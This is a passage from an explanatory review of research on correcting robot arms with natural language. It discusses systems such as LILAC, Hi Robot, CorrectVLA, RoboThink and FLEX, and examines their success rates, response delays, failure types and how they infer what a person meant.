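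"Tilt down" means the same movement wherever the hand is, while "towards the blue marker" depends on where the marker is. LILAC used the language model GPT-3 to sort sentences into these two kinds. For sentences like "tilt down", it withheld the objects' positions from the network, so the network could learn "to the left" from one recorded example instead of several in different places. LILAC needed only 50 demonstrations for five tasks and less than two hours of recorded corrections.

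Twelve university students tried LILAC on a real robot arm. Each did three of the five tasks, twice per task, with LILAC and with two other methods trained on the same demonstrations. One was a policy that carried out the instruction by itself, and the other was a joystick system that accepted an initial instruction but no corrections. The students were significantly more successful with LILAC at grasping the object, moving it to its destination and completing the task. LILAC also had the highest success rate at reaching the object, but that difference was not statistically significant. On the plant-watering task, the policy working alone knocked over the cup. The students significantly preferred LILAC on six of seven survey measures, including ease of use.

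*No, to the Right* also reports that some people soon stopped using the controls from the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving the hand along one axis at a time. The system was supposed to replace that tedious kind of control. LILAC interprets each sentence without regard to earlier ones, so "undo that" and "no, the other way" don't work. When people said "rotate", some meant from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

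LILAC suits someone who wants to steer the robot. The owner of the coffee arm would rather read the newspaper until the coffee arrives, so they need a robot that can continue on its own after a correction.

### Replacing the robot's next command

Many current robots use two networks. A high-level policy processes images of the scene and outputs short commands in plain words, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the current command and the camera images into movements. Because the commands are in ordinary language, a person can speak a command that temporarily replaces the one from the high-level policy.

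Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, write this as

$$\pi_{\text{deploy}}(a_t \mid o_{t-k:t}) = \begin{cases} \pi_L(a_t \mid o_t, \ell^{\text{user}}) & \text{if the person intervenes} \\ \pi_L(a_t \mid o_t, \ell^{H}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the low-level policy, $a_t$ is the movement at time $t$, and $o_t$ is what the robot senses at that time, while $o_{t-k:t}$ also includes the last few seconds. The command $\ell^{H}$ comes from the high-level policy, which chooses a new one every four seconds, and $\ell^{\text{user}}$ is what the person said. The low-level policy treats both the same way. The person first says "stop" or "pardon" and then gives the correction. The software also saves the sentence to retrain the high-level policy later.

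This works only if the low-level policy can already carry out the correction, so the researchers recorded demonstrations of corrections as well as of the tasks. Whenever an operator watching a trial wished they could tell the robot to adjust its gripper slightly, the researchers recorded that adjustment and its wording. For one task, the training data contained 1,054 different commands, including "wiggle" and "shake the bag a little".

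The two-armed robot had three tasks. It packed a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, with about two millimetres to spare around the tape holder. It also made trail mix by scooping three ingredients into a bag, and wiped twelve sticky gummy bears off a plate. The researchers ran 20 trials of each task under each condition. The people giving the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, but operators like them had recorded the demonstrations, so they probably knew which phrases would work.

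| Task | Success without corrections | Gain while a person gives corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for all three | 25 to 50 points, depending on the stage |
| Making trail mix | 55% for one ingredient, 35% for two, 20% for all three | 30 to 45 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 85% for picking up plate and sponge; 60% of gummy bears removed | 15 to 25 points |

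The gains must be in percentage points, because the robot never packed all three items without help, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The improvement "from 15% to 50%" in the paper's introduction matches the smallest and largest gains in the table, though it reads like a rise in the success rate. The paper also gives a figure of 20%, which seems to describe the robot after retraining.

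With 20 trials, a gain of 15 percentage points is only three more successes, so the smaller gains could partly be luck. The larger ones are harder to explain that way, and every stage of every task improved. But even with a person correcting it verbally, the robot failed to get all three items into the bag in at least half of its trials. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the low-level policy. A person who sees what is wrong can say "move to the left", but the policy still has to move the hand by the right amount.

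### A vocabulary of small movements

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, describes a similar system with much finer-scale commands. Before each movement, the network chooses a phrase such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", then works out the movement from the phrase, the task and the camera image. A program wrote the more than 2,500 phrases by comparing successive positions of the robot's hand in 100,000 demonstrations, naming the main directions of movement and joining the names together.

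A person can see the phrase the network has chosen and replace it, either by pressing a key and typing a different one or by using a shortcut for a common phrase. At regular intervals, the software prompts the person to keep the new phrase, change it or hand control back to the network.

The phrases come from a fixed set, but the robot adapts its movements to the scene. When told "move arm forward" in front of a napkin dispenser, it moved its arm toward the dispenser and tilted it slightly for the grasp. When told the same thing near a cereal dispenser, it angled its arm downward and turned its gripper to avoid a collision. A single "forward" routine that did both would be very hard to write by hand.

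On eight difficult kitchen tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, the robot succeeded 40% of the time by itself and almost every time when a person corrected the phrases. This comparison slightly overstates how well the method works, because the person could step in as often as necessary, and a task done mostly through typed movements is close to remote control. Belkhale and colleagues also note that when the arm overshoots after "move arm left", correcting it with phrases can be slower than steering it directly.

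In *Yell At Your Robot*, a person can say "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which no combination of directions like "forward" and "left" can express. RT-H uses such directions, and it has the advantage when a task is new to the robot because they apply to any task. Kwon and colleagues pair a minimal language correction for frozen VLAs with a classification of robot failures to find out what a single sentence can fix.

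### What newer robots do with an interjection

When someone clearing a table tells a helper "that's not trash", the helper has to work out which object "that" is and what to do with it. A low-level policy that receives those words as a command has little information to act on. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) instead sends the person's words to the high-level policy, a vision-language model with about three billion weights. This model uses the camera images to interpret the remark, then issues a command that the low-level policy can follow. In the paper's example, the robot was holding a bowl and put it back down. The high-level policy can also produce a sentence for the robot to speak, such as a confirmation or a question. After a remark like "leave it alone", the person signals when the robot may return to its earlier task.

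To train the high-level policy, the researchers needed many examples of people interrupting robots, but they had few. They gave a larger vision-language model images from recorded demonstrations, along with the command the robot was following at the time, such as "pick up the KitKat", and asked it to invent a user remark that might have led to that command. When trained without these invented remarks, the policy ignored "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches for people who had said not to.

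Hi Robot cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted both the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy averaged more than 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, in the same role. GPT-4o tended to lose context once the robot started touching things, and at one point issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". A VLA without a high-level policy did not react to remarks during the task.

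When an expert typed the commands in place of Hi Robot's command-issuing network, the low-level policy carried them out almost perfectly. Hi Robot's remaining errors therefore came mostly from choosing the wrong command, whereas the main limit in *Yell At Your Robot* was the robot's movements. Physical Intelligence, the company behind Hi Robot, kept a separate command-issuing network in its later π0.7.

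Other recent robots can listen, speak and move at the same time. *VITA-E* (2025) describes one that answers questions without pausing its work. In tests, it stopped speaking when interrupted and halted on an emergency command every time, and it switched to a new task in 93.3% of trials. In the failed trials, the robot answered the new request aloud but carried on with the old task, so an owner who heard the reply and looked away might not notice the mistake in time. *Embodied Interaction Policy* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that stops talking when a person interrupts, listens, and then responds to the updated request. It also reacts to coughs and the sound of something breaking. Its demonstrations involve speech and gestures but not handling objects.

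### How quickly the words have to work

"Don't spill on the laptop!" takes about two seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time, before software has begun to interpret the complete sentence.

Interpreting the sentence adds more delay. VITA-E took an average of 2.26 seconds to reply to a spoken question. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), an assembly robot took about 30 seconds to start moving after an instruction. One model took 17.7 seconds to choose an action, and another took about 13 seconds to check the choice. Models that answer without reasoning first could cut each round to a few seconds, but their answers were less stable.

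A robot's motors need new commands many times a second. LILAC sends them ten times a second, and the demonstrations for *Yell At Your Robot* contain 50 arm positions per second. A large model that takes seconds to answer can't keep up, so most designs run their parts at different speeds. Hi Robot's high-level policy issues a command every second, or immediately when the person speaks, while the low-level policy keeps the arm moving. RT-H uses a single network with 55 billion weights to choose phrases and compute movements. Running it twice in a row for every movement would double the delay, so RT-H chooses the next phrase while it computes the movement for the current one.

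The low-level policy adds another delay. VLAs usually produce a chunk of movements at a time, and *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) points out that the robot ignores new observations until the chunk is finished. With a chunk of 50 movements at 50 per second, the robot could take almost a second to start responding to a correction that arrives just after the chunk begins. The paper proposes adjusting the chunk with new observations while the robot executes it.

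*Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) lets a robot start moving before the person finishes speaking, as soon as the first part of an instruction makes clear where to go. On a small arm with spoken instructions, this cut the average time for a task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate. Doing the same with corrections would be riskier, because the first object the person mentions may be the wrong one, as in "Not the red cup, the blue one".

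The "stop" command in *Yell At Your Robot* avoids much of the problem because it is quick to say and, like a stop button, needs no grounding. Once the arm has halted, the owner has time to explain about the laptop, and a few seconds of computation do no harm unless the cup was already tipping.

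## Which mistakes can a sentence fix?

Once the arm has stopped, the owner has time to explain what went wrong, but the explanation will not always help. Telling the arm to reach a little lower may help if it closed its gripper a centimetre too high when reaching for the cup, but not if it picked up the sugar bowl instead.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments with the relocated robot arm, in which one sentence fixed a whole series of trials, as part of an attempt to tell which mistakes a sentence can fix. They call their method CorrectVLA and first published it in August as *Training-Free Action Correction for VLA Model Failures via Language Feedback*.

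### Four kinds of failure

Researchers tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tabletop tasks that differ from the ones used to fine-tune the models. They then sorted the failed tasks, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5, by what the robot did.

| Kind of failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Handles the wrong object after misreading words about place or relation | 47% | 50% |
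| Perception | Ignores the object it needs | 25% | 22% |
| Misjudged movement | Reaches the right object but grasps too shallowly or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Does the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 6% |

The shares are nearly the same for two models with different designs, which Kwon and colleagues take as a sign that the shares reflect VLAs in general. But both models were fine-tuned on data from the same family of simulated tasks, which could also explain the similarity. Real robots may fail in different proportions.

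CorrectVLA can repair only the misjudged movements, less than a quarter of the total. The reason lies in what it does with the sentence.

### From a sentence to a push

A person watches a complete failed attempt and then says, for example, "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model breaks this into four parts:

- the dimension, here the vertical axis;
- the direction, down, which counts as −1;
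- the size, "more";
- the time window, from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds after the start.

Each size word stands for a range of numbers. "Slightly" is 0.3 to 0.5, "more" is 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" is 0.8 to 1.0. The language model picks a value within the range, say 0.65, and the direction turns it into $w = -0.65$. On every later attempt, the software adds a push to the policy's own vertical command $a_z$:

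$$a_z^{\text{corrected}}(t) = a_z(t) + w\,\phi(t)$$

The function $\phi$ spreads the push over the window so that the arm doesn't jerk. It rises from 0 at 1.0 seconds to 1 at 1.5 seconds and returns to 0 by 2.0 seconds. At 1.25 seconds, the push is therefore half its full size, or −0.325. Outside the window, the policy's commands go to the motors unchanged.

The policy doesn't receive the sentence as input, so the method can be used even with a policy that responds little to language, but this also limits what the method can do. A push specifies only a direction and an amount, not an object. If the arm is mistakenly heading for the sugar bowl, the push lowers the gripper over the bowl, and a second later the policy is still directing the arm to pick it up. A push also can't correct an arm that doesn't go for the cup or stops halfway through a task, because the arm isn't close enough to success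 for a small movement to complete the task.

### What the push repaired

On 40 familiar simulated tasks, π0.5 failed 139 of 2,000 trials, and the corrections recovered 65 of them. On 90 unfamiliar tasks, it failed 328 of 450 trials, and the corrections recovered 33. That is a much smaller share, but most of the 328 failures were of kinds the method can't fix. If misjudged movements, which it can fix, made up the same share of failed trials as of failed tasks, they accounted for about 72 of the failures, and the corrections recovered a little under half of those.

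The overall success rates are more doubtful. They rose from 93.0% to 96.3% on the familiar tasks and from 27.1% to 34.4% on the unfamiliar ones, but those totals add the recovered failures to the original successes without subtracting any successes that the push turned into failures. The software applied each correction to every attempt at a task, so there could have been some.

The real arm did much better. Kwon and colleagues tested it with its base moved, in a smaller set of trials than the series described earlier. It succeeded in 2 of 20 pick-and-place trials without the correction and 19 of 20 with it. With the correction, it never failed with a familiar object, even in a new place, and it succeeded in 4 of 5 trials when both the object and the place were new.

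Moving the base probably explains much of the difference. It made the arm miss in a similar way each time, so the same push suited nearly every attempt. When a policy usually succeeds and its failures have different causes, a fixed push can also disturb attempts that would have succeeded without it.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, found a similar effect with corrections that a network learned by trial and error rather than from sentences. The network adjusted the movements of a frozen policy on 18 simulated tasks that the network had not been trained on. On the nine tasks that the policy almost never managed alone, success rose by 31 to 42 percentage points, and the adjustments spoiled at most 2% of trials. On the five that the policy already managed at least half the time, two versions of the network still helped, but a third, trained with no penalty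 for large corrections, lowered success by 2 points. Halving every correction reduced the harm in all three versions and raised overall success. An owner using CorrectVLA would do well to correct repeated mistakes rather than single slips, and to try "slightly" first.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the number the software picks for a word like "more" may not match what the person meant, so a correction may take several rounds. They add that one correction may not suit every attempt if the failures vary. The corrections they print are terse and give a direction, an amount and a time, as in "down little, 2.0–2.3s". The coffee arm's owner would more likely say "you nearly dropped it", and the experiments don't show how well the method would handle a comment like that.

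### Why a model's own corrections failed

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a VLM could write these corrections without a person. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, watched videos of the failed attempts and chose the axis, amount and timing of each correction. It recovered none of the failures, in simulation or on the real arm. Human corrections in the same format worked, so the format can't be the cause. According to them, the model could not reliably estimate from video how far the movement had missed.

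VLMs are much better at correcting a plan. In *KitchenVLM* (2026), a robot's original plans failed in all 30 real trials. One plan put an eggplant on top of a pot that still had its lid on. After a VLM corrected the plans, the share of task conditions the robot met rose from 0.08 to 0.88. A model only has to recognise the lid to see that it is in the way, but it has to judge depth to see that a gripper let go slightly too high. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives the gripper error as an example of one that a person spots at once and a VLM tends to miss.

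A newer model would probably do better, though perhaps not by enough. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot directly and came first of 43 systems, with an average score of 28.97, compared with 1.13 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But on tasks that demand precision, Astra scored 12.65, about half the score of the robot policy in second place.

Better measurements may matter more than a better model. *RoboThink* added a hidden drift to every motor command of a simulated robot, which pushed its hand off course. A VLM, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, estimated the drift from camera images and a table comparing the movement the policy had commanded with the movement the hand had made. In one test, a simple program subtracted this estimate from the frozen policy's commands, which is almost the same operation as CorrectVLA's push. Success rose from 9%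 to 84% when the drift was the same on every axis, and from 42% to 93% when it was random.

So a model can work out the size of a push if it has numbers. This problem was easier than GPT-5 mini's, because the drift was constant within each trial and the prompt included a warning about possible drift. But most robots already record their commands and joint movements, and a designer could give a model that record along with the video.

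### Does the policy use what the words say?

Adding the correction to the policy's instruction ("Pick up the cup. Reach a little lower.") would be simpler than using the push, and a VLA accepts any sentence. But the policy may respond to the extra words without using their meaning. Fast-WAM's planned movement, for example, shifted the same way for opposite corrections.

In *RoboThink*, adding the VLM's feedback to the instruction cut Fast-WAM's success rate under random drift from 42% to 16%. Even without drift, adding a 38-word note with no useful content cut the success rate from 96% to 51%.

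In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a general problem. They collected failed attempts by five VLAs in simulation and had a VLM write a one- or two-sentence correction for each. They checked 50 of the corrections by hand, and 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each failed attempt with the correction, with an inverted correction that gave the opposite advice, and with no correction but a different random seed.

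| Share of failed attempts that succeeded on the rerun | Plain retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

All five models did best when they retried without a correction. That comparison is slightly biased against the corrections, because the corrected reruns kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between good and bad advice doesn't have this bias, and good advice wasn't clearly better than bad for any of the models.

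The plain retries also matter for CorrectVLA, which assumes that no failed trial would succeed on a second try without a correction. Some of its 65 recovered trials might have succeeded anyway. None of the reruns with GPT-5 mini succeeded, which is some reassurance because they had the same second chance, but a badly aimed push could also have ruined attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

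Park and colleagues suspect that the training data are the cause. A typical recording has one instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", for everything the arm does. The network can learn to use the words only to identify the task and rely on the camera for the rest. Sometimes it barely needs the words. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without instructions that completed 44.6% of its test tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that VLAs given a new instruction in a familiar scene tend to carry out the task they know from training.

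To test their explanation, Park and colleagues retrained the five models on the same movements, but added a sentence describing each segment, such as one telling the arm to move left. The arm then moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of cases, compared with 53% for models retrained without the new sentences, which is barely better than a coin toss. However, the robots did not consistently succeed at their tasks more often.

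They also failed a test that resembles the coffee arm's problem, where the owner says "go round the laptop". A transparent barrier, invisible to the robot's camera, stood on one side of a carrot, and the robot was told which side was open. Some attempts ended with the carrot in the right place, but only after the gripper had passed over the barrier. The models had learned to obey "left" and "up" but not instructions about which side to approach from, because the new training sentences rarely included them.

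*RoboThink* describes a more thorough fix for the drift problem. During training, the software paired the same situation with different pieces of feedback, each with its own matching movement. Because the camera image was identical, the network could only get the movement right by reading the feedback. The researchers also gave the feedback only to the part of the network that produces movements, and not to the part that represents how the scene will unfold, where it didn't help. After this training, the policy moved almost exactly in the direction described, and the other way when the feedback was reversed. Success rose to 87% under the uniform drift and 84% under the random one.

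Without any drift, success fell from 96% to 89% because the VLM sometimes reported a problem that wasn't there. The policy also never received free-form speech, only stock phrases like "push right, slightly" that software produced from the VLM's findings. The whole study took place in simulation.

### Changing the goal, and undoing first

About half of the failures in CorrectVLA's tests were misunderstood tasks. A better instruction can fix some of these, because plain instructions are the one kind of sentence a VLA has learned to read. Kwon and colleagues write that such failures need further training, which is too pessimistic for those cases.

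Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a robot succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time after "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time after "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" only 6% of the time. An owner could not guess which wording would work. Watts and Cui had a language model study many such results and write 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never saying "dish". A second model then rewrote each request according to the rules before the robot moved. This raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning but made no difference on other tasks.

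A better instruction is often not enough once the robot has started. *RoboThink* tests a case in which the robot starts the wrong task and the user corrects it a moment later. Two policies then completed the right task in 7% and 20% of trials, although both had been trained on it. Their training recordings began with the arm in its starting position, not halfway through another task with the wrong object in its gripper.

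The remedy, which the paper calls "undo before redo", is to replay the arm's commands in reverse order and in the opposite direction, keeping the gripper open. This returns the arm to roughly where it began, and the software then issues the new instruction. Success rose to 91% and 100% without retraining. When the user changed only the object, as in "the milk, not the butter", both policies fetched the right one every time.

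The same method worked when the robot had misheard the request and only the VLM had the correct one, provided the arm backed up as soon as the VLM changed the instruction. When the software instead waited for the VLM to report that the robot was off task, one policy's success rate fell from 96% to 56%.

This undo method is cruder than the one Thierauf and colleagues used to get the soda off the plate, because it only retraces the arm's movements. That works if the arm has just reached toward the butter. But an arm holding a full cup of coffee must not open its gripper, and retracing its movements won't clean up coffee it has already spilled on a keyboard.

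### Learning what to say, and when to say nothing

The owner knows what they want but doesn't know which words the policy responds to. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a small VLM to find those words. The VLM looks at the scene several times a second and gives a frozen VLA its next short instruction.

To train it, they had one model describe videos of the robot at work, step by step, and another write 16 variations of each description. Then they let the robot try them. For each variation they estimated the improvement

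$$\Delta = P(\text{success with the new wording}) - P(\text{success with the original instruction})$$

and trained the small VLM on the best one. Finding it took about 320 runs per task on a real arm, so this is work for a manufacturer and not for a household.

Performance on some tasks got worse whatever the wording, and the trained VLM could make it worse in unfamiliar scenes. Jeong and colleagues therefore added a predictor that estimates $\Delta$ from the first camera image and the task before the robot moves. If the estimate is too low, the robot gets the original instruction.

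The threshold is set by conformal prediction. The researchers collect cases in which the new wording is known to have done harm, and set the threshold high enough that few of them would pass. With 19 such cases and a tolerated error of 10%, the threshold is the eighteenth-lowest estimate. Another harmful case of the same sort is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 possible ranks, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being above the threshold.

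On the real arm, the calibrated system raised average success on four training tasks from 50% to 82.5%. It made the most difference when the robot had to put a bowl on a microwave and close the door, with the request reworded. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of trials with the original instruction and 46.7% with the new wording, which calibration raised to 70%. Across the real-robot tests, the system intervened in 2.2% of the cases where intervening would do harm, down from 61.1%. The 10% guarantee holds only while new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which may not be true in a stranger's kitchen.

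The system can also react to changes. After the arm put a green cube in the blue basket, a person took it out. The VLA alone then put the cube in the orange basket. When the small VLM was monitoring, the robot received a new instruction naming the blue basket and put the cube there.

### When the skill is missing

Jeong and colleagues also tried their system on 13 new combinations of things the VLA had learned separately. On one, putting soup and butter in a basket, better wording raised the success rate from 36% to 88%. On seven others, the robot never succeeded with any wording, and training the VLA further on its own successful runs didn't help either.

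A correction to the movement also cannot supply a whole missing skill. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes software that detects when a frozen π0.5 is going off course and steers its next movements in a better direction. The software cannot produce a recovery that π0.5 cannot represent, and the arm still failed at tight alignments that required a sense of touch. CorrectVLA's push can take the arm somewhere the policy would not have gone, but it lasts only about a second, and the policy then has to continue from there. *RoboThink* reports only 20% success when objects, lighting or the camera changed partway through a task, even with a capable VLM giving advice.

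Whether a sentence can fix the coffee arm's mistake depends largely on what the policy already does well. If the arm carries cups smoothly but sets them down too far to the left, a push will probably fix it. If it fetches tea instead of coffee, a new instruction should work. "Go round the laptop" is harder. Adding it to the instruction may do nothing or make things worse, and a push to the right between the second and third seconds would work only until somebody moved the laptop.

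## How does the robot work out what the person meant?

The arm will keep clear of the laptop wherever the laptop is only if the correction changes the goal the arm plans toward. The owner's words only partly determine that change. An owner who says "Don't spill on the laptop!" may be worried about this laptop, all electronics, or anything that liquid ruins, including a passport. The words also don't specify what the arm has to be carrying for the correction to apply. The owner probably wants the same detour with tea or soup, but not with a dry spoon.

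A robot can interpret what a person meant too narrowly or too broadly, and *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives an example of both mistakes. A robot sees people keep coffee away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops, when the people meant to keep liquids away from anything water can damage. The robot would then take an unnecessary detour around the laptop when carrying a spoon, but would carry a full cup of coffee straight over a phone, where it could spill.

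### How a new feature changes the path

Much of the research on this problem uses a linear reward function, which multiplies each feature of a path by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R_\theta(\tau) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\tau) + \theta_2\Phi_2(\tau) + \dots$$

Here $\tau$ is the path, each $\Phi_i$ is a feature, such as the path's length, and each $\theta_i$ is a weight for how much the person cares about that feature. The robot takes the path with the highest total.

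Suppose the arm can carry the cup 1.0 metre straight across the keyboard or 1.4 metres around it. If length is the only feature, with a weight of −5 per metre, the short path scores −5 and the detour −7, so the arm crosses the keyboard. The owner's correction adds a second feature, the distance travelled within 40 centimetres of the laptop, which is 0.5 metres on the short path and zero on the detour. With a weight of −10 per metre, the short path now scores −5 − 5 = −10, the detour still scores −7, and the arm goes round. It will also go round if the laptop is moved to the other end of the table, because the feature depends on where the laptop is. Like the costs in Sharma and colleagues' planner, though, the feature only discourages crossing, whereas a safety limit would forbid it. The arm would cross again if the shortest detour were longer than 2 metres.

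The software still has to find the weight of −10. One way is to infer it from demonstrations, on the assumption that people usually choose better paths but not always:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \propto e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$$

Given only these two paths, a person with the weights above would demonstrate the detour about 95% of the time and the short path about 5%. The software works backwards, estimating the weights from the demonstrations by favouring those that would have made the demonstrations likely.

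This works only if the robot's list of features includes the one that explains the person's choice. If length is the only feature, the robot can account for a detour only by giving longer trips a higher reward. After watching ten detours, it would infer that its owner prefers longer routes.

### Adding, generalising and masking features

FLEX, the system behind the coffee scene, uses language to choose the features and uses demonstrations to set their weights. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes how a language model edits the list of features in three steps after each correction.

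The model first checks whether the existing features already account for what the person said. If they don't, it adds a new feature by naming it and writing a short program to compute it. In the example program for the arm, the feature measures how far the hand is inside a 40-centimetre circle around an object at each of 21 moments along the path.

To generalise from the correction, the model next writes down why the person might have given it, for instance to protect devices from liquid. It then broadens any feature that this purpose covers, using labels that come with each object in the simulation. The laptop's labels include "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's include "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". "Metal" would cover both devices, but also every fork on the table. "Electronic" fits the purpose, so the model changes "distance to the laptop" to "distance to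 electronics".

The last step is masking, which removes features that no longer matter. In the coffee scene, the model removed a feature for a wooden bowl from the list. Masking comes last so that the model evaluates each feature in its final form.

### How well FLEX worked

The researchers first tested FLEX in a simulated nine-by-nine grid. In one version, a robot crosses a kitchen with a stove, a kettle and a fridge, and the person says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot should learn to avoid both hot appliances and ignore the fridge. Seven scenarios each began with a different faulty list of features. The score, called normalised reward, is 0 for the worst possible path and 1 for the best.

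| Method | Feature missing | Feature too specific | Irrelevant feature | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Across the seven scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 and the other methods between 0.43 and 1.00. The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three steps, so a method that could perform only one of them was likely to do badly in at least one scenario. The method in the bottom row is a fairer comparison because it used the same language model, GPT-4o, and could make any change to the list. It scored 0.99 when the list needed one addition and one removal, but 0.64 when the list needed only an addition. Splitting the work into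 steps seems to have made the model more reliable.

In 105 separate trials of each step, the model made a wrong edit in 9 trials when adding, 6 when generalising and 4 when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one error.

The next test used a simulated arm and a series of five corrections, with the objects changing in between. In the coffee version, the person first says to go near the bowl, wrongly thinking that it matters. A laptop appears, and the person says not to spill on it. Then the bowl overlaps the laptop, so the first two corrections conflict, and the person says to ignore the bowl. At the fourth stage, a phone lies against the laptop. The arm avoids both, and the person is satisfied. But a robot that has learned only about laptops would do the same, because any path clear of the laptop is also clear of the phone. Its failure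 to learn about phones shows only at the fifth stage, when somebody takes the laptop away.

FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept scoring well at every stage. It also did so in two other versions, with a lit candle near tissues and a bowling ball near a wineglass. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they picked up irrelevant features and fitted the latest arrangement of objects too closely. A correction that helped when the owner gave it can therefore do harm later.

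Twelve people then taught the simulated arm by typing five corrections for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on task performance, understanding of intent and avoiding unintended changes. The difference between FLEX and the method that only removes features was significant only for understanding of intent. FLEX was not significantly easier to use than either method.

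The researchers used simulation for safety because some rival methods made the arm move erratically. They later combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right preference by the end of the series.

The study also didn't test unusual preferences. The researchers told the participants what to teach, for example to avoid electronics while carrying coffee. A language model gets this kind of preference right because people have written about it so often. Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, told Chu that such models learn that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working." They have no such writing to learn from when an owner would rather protect an heirloom table than a scrap laptop. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

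FLEX also uses sentences only to decide which features matter, not how much they matter. If the owner says, "Stay even further away from the laptop," FLEX adds nothing, because the list already has a feature for that distance. The owner wants that feature to have a more negative weight, perhaps −20 instead of −10.

### How far to generalise

GIFT, published seven months before FLEX, tests only the generalising step, and uses demonstrations instead of sentences. A language model compares what a person did with what the robot would have done and writes down the person's likely intent. When the robot later meets a new object, the model checks whether that object plays the same role as one from training. If it does, the robot scores the new object as if it were the old one. For example, the robot might treat a phone as a laptop and a napkin as irrelevant.

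One demonstration can fit several intents. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be packing art supplies or only painting supplies, and modelling clay belongs in the bag only if they are packing art supplies in general. Similar names or looks are a poor guide to what else belongs. Software that compared words matched the paintbrush with a toothbrush, and software that compared images matched it with a broomstick.

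Amin and colleagues tested how often GIFT could predict which of two paths a person would prefer, using more than 50 objects that were not in its training data. It beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. Without an intent to work from, the same language model missed many relevant objects. But the model sometimes described the intent too broadly or too narrowly, in ways the researchers could not predict, and GIFT has no way to abstain when it is uncertain. In such cases, a household robot could ask the person whether a correction also applies to another object, such as a phone.

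### What different kinds of sentence reveal

FLEX treats every correction as a comment on the list of features. Remarks such as "good job" and "you should have gone left" are also evidence of what a person wants. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) sorts these remarks into three kinds and links each to a different set of features.

- Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", refers to the features of what the robot just did.
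- Imperative feedback, such as "You should have gone round", refers to the features of what it should have done.
- Descriptive feedback, such as "I don't like coffee near the laptop", refers directly to the features it names.

A program rates how positive or negative the remark is, which gives a number $\zeta$. The software then looks for weights $w$ that explain it:

$$\zeta \approx f^\top w$$

where $f$ lists the features the remark refers to, with their shares adding up to 1. Suppose the arm has just carried the cup low, slowly and round the laptop, and the owner says something that rates +17. Each of the three features gets a share of one third, so the software learns only that their weights average about 17. The owner might care about just one of them. A descriptive remark about the laptop puts the whole number on one weight.

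The researchers had 104 pairs play an online game to see how people teach when they can say anything. One player collected coloured shapes, while the other, the teacher, knew which shapes were valuable and sent messages between rounds. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as their partners improved. Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%.

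When software replaced the human learner and worked with new teachers, a version that took remarks literally scored 34.7% of the maximum. Another version also assumed that features mentioned without comment are good and that unmentioned features don't matter. It scored 42.8%, close to the human learners' 44.3%, although the humans had the advantage of seeing their scores.

The second assumption works better in a game with a few shapes and colours than in a kitchen, where an owner who mentions only the laptop still cares about the cat.

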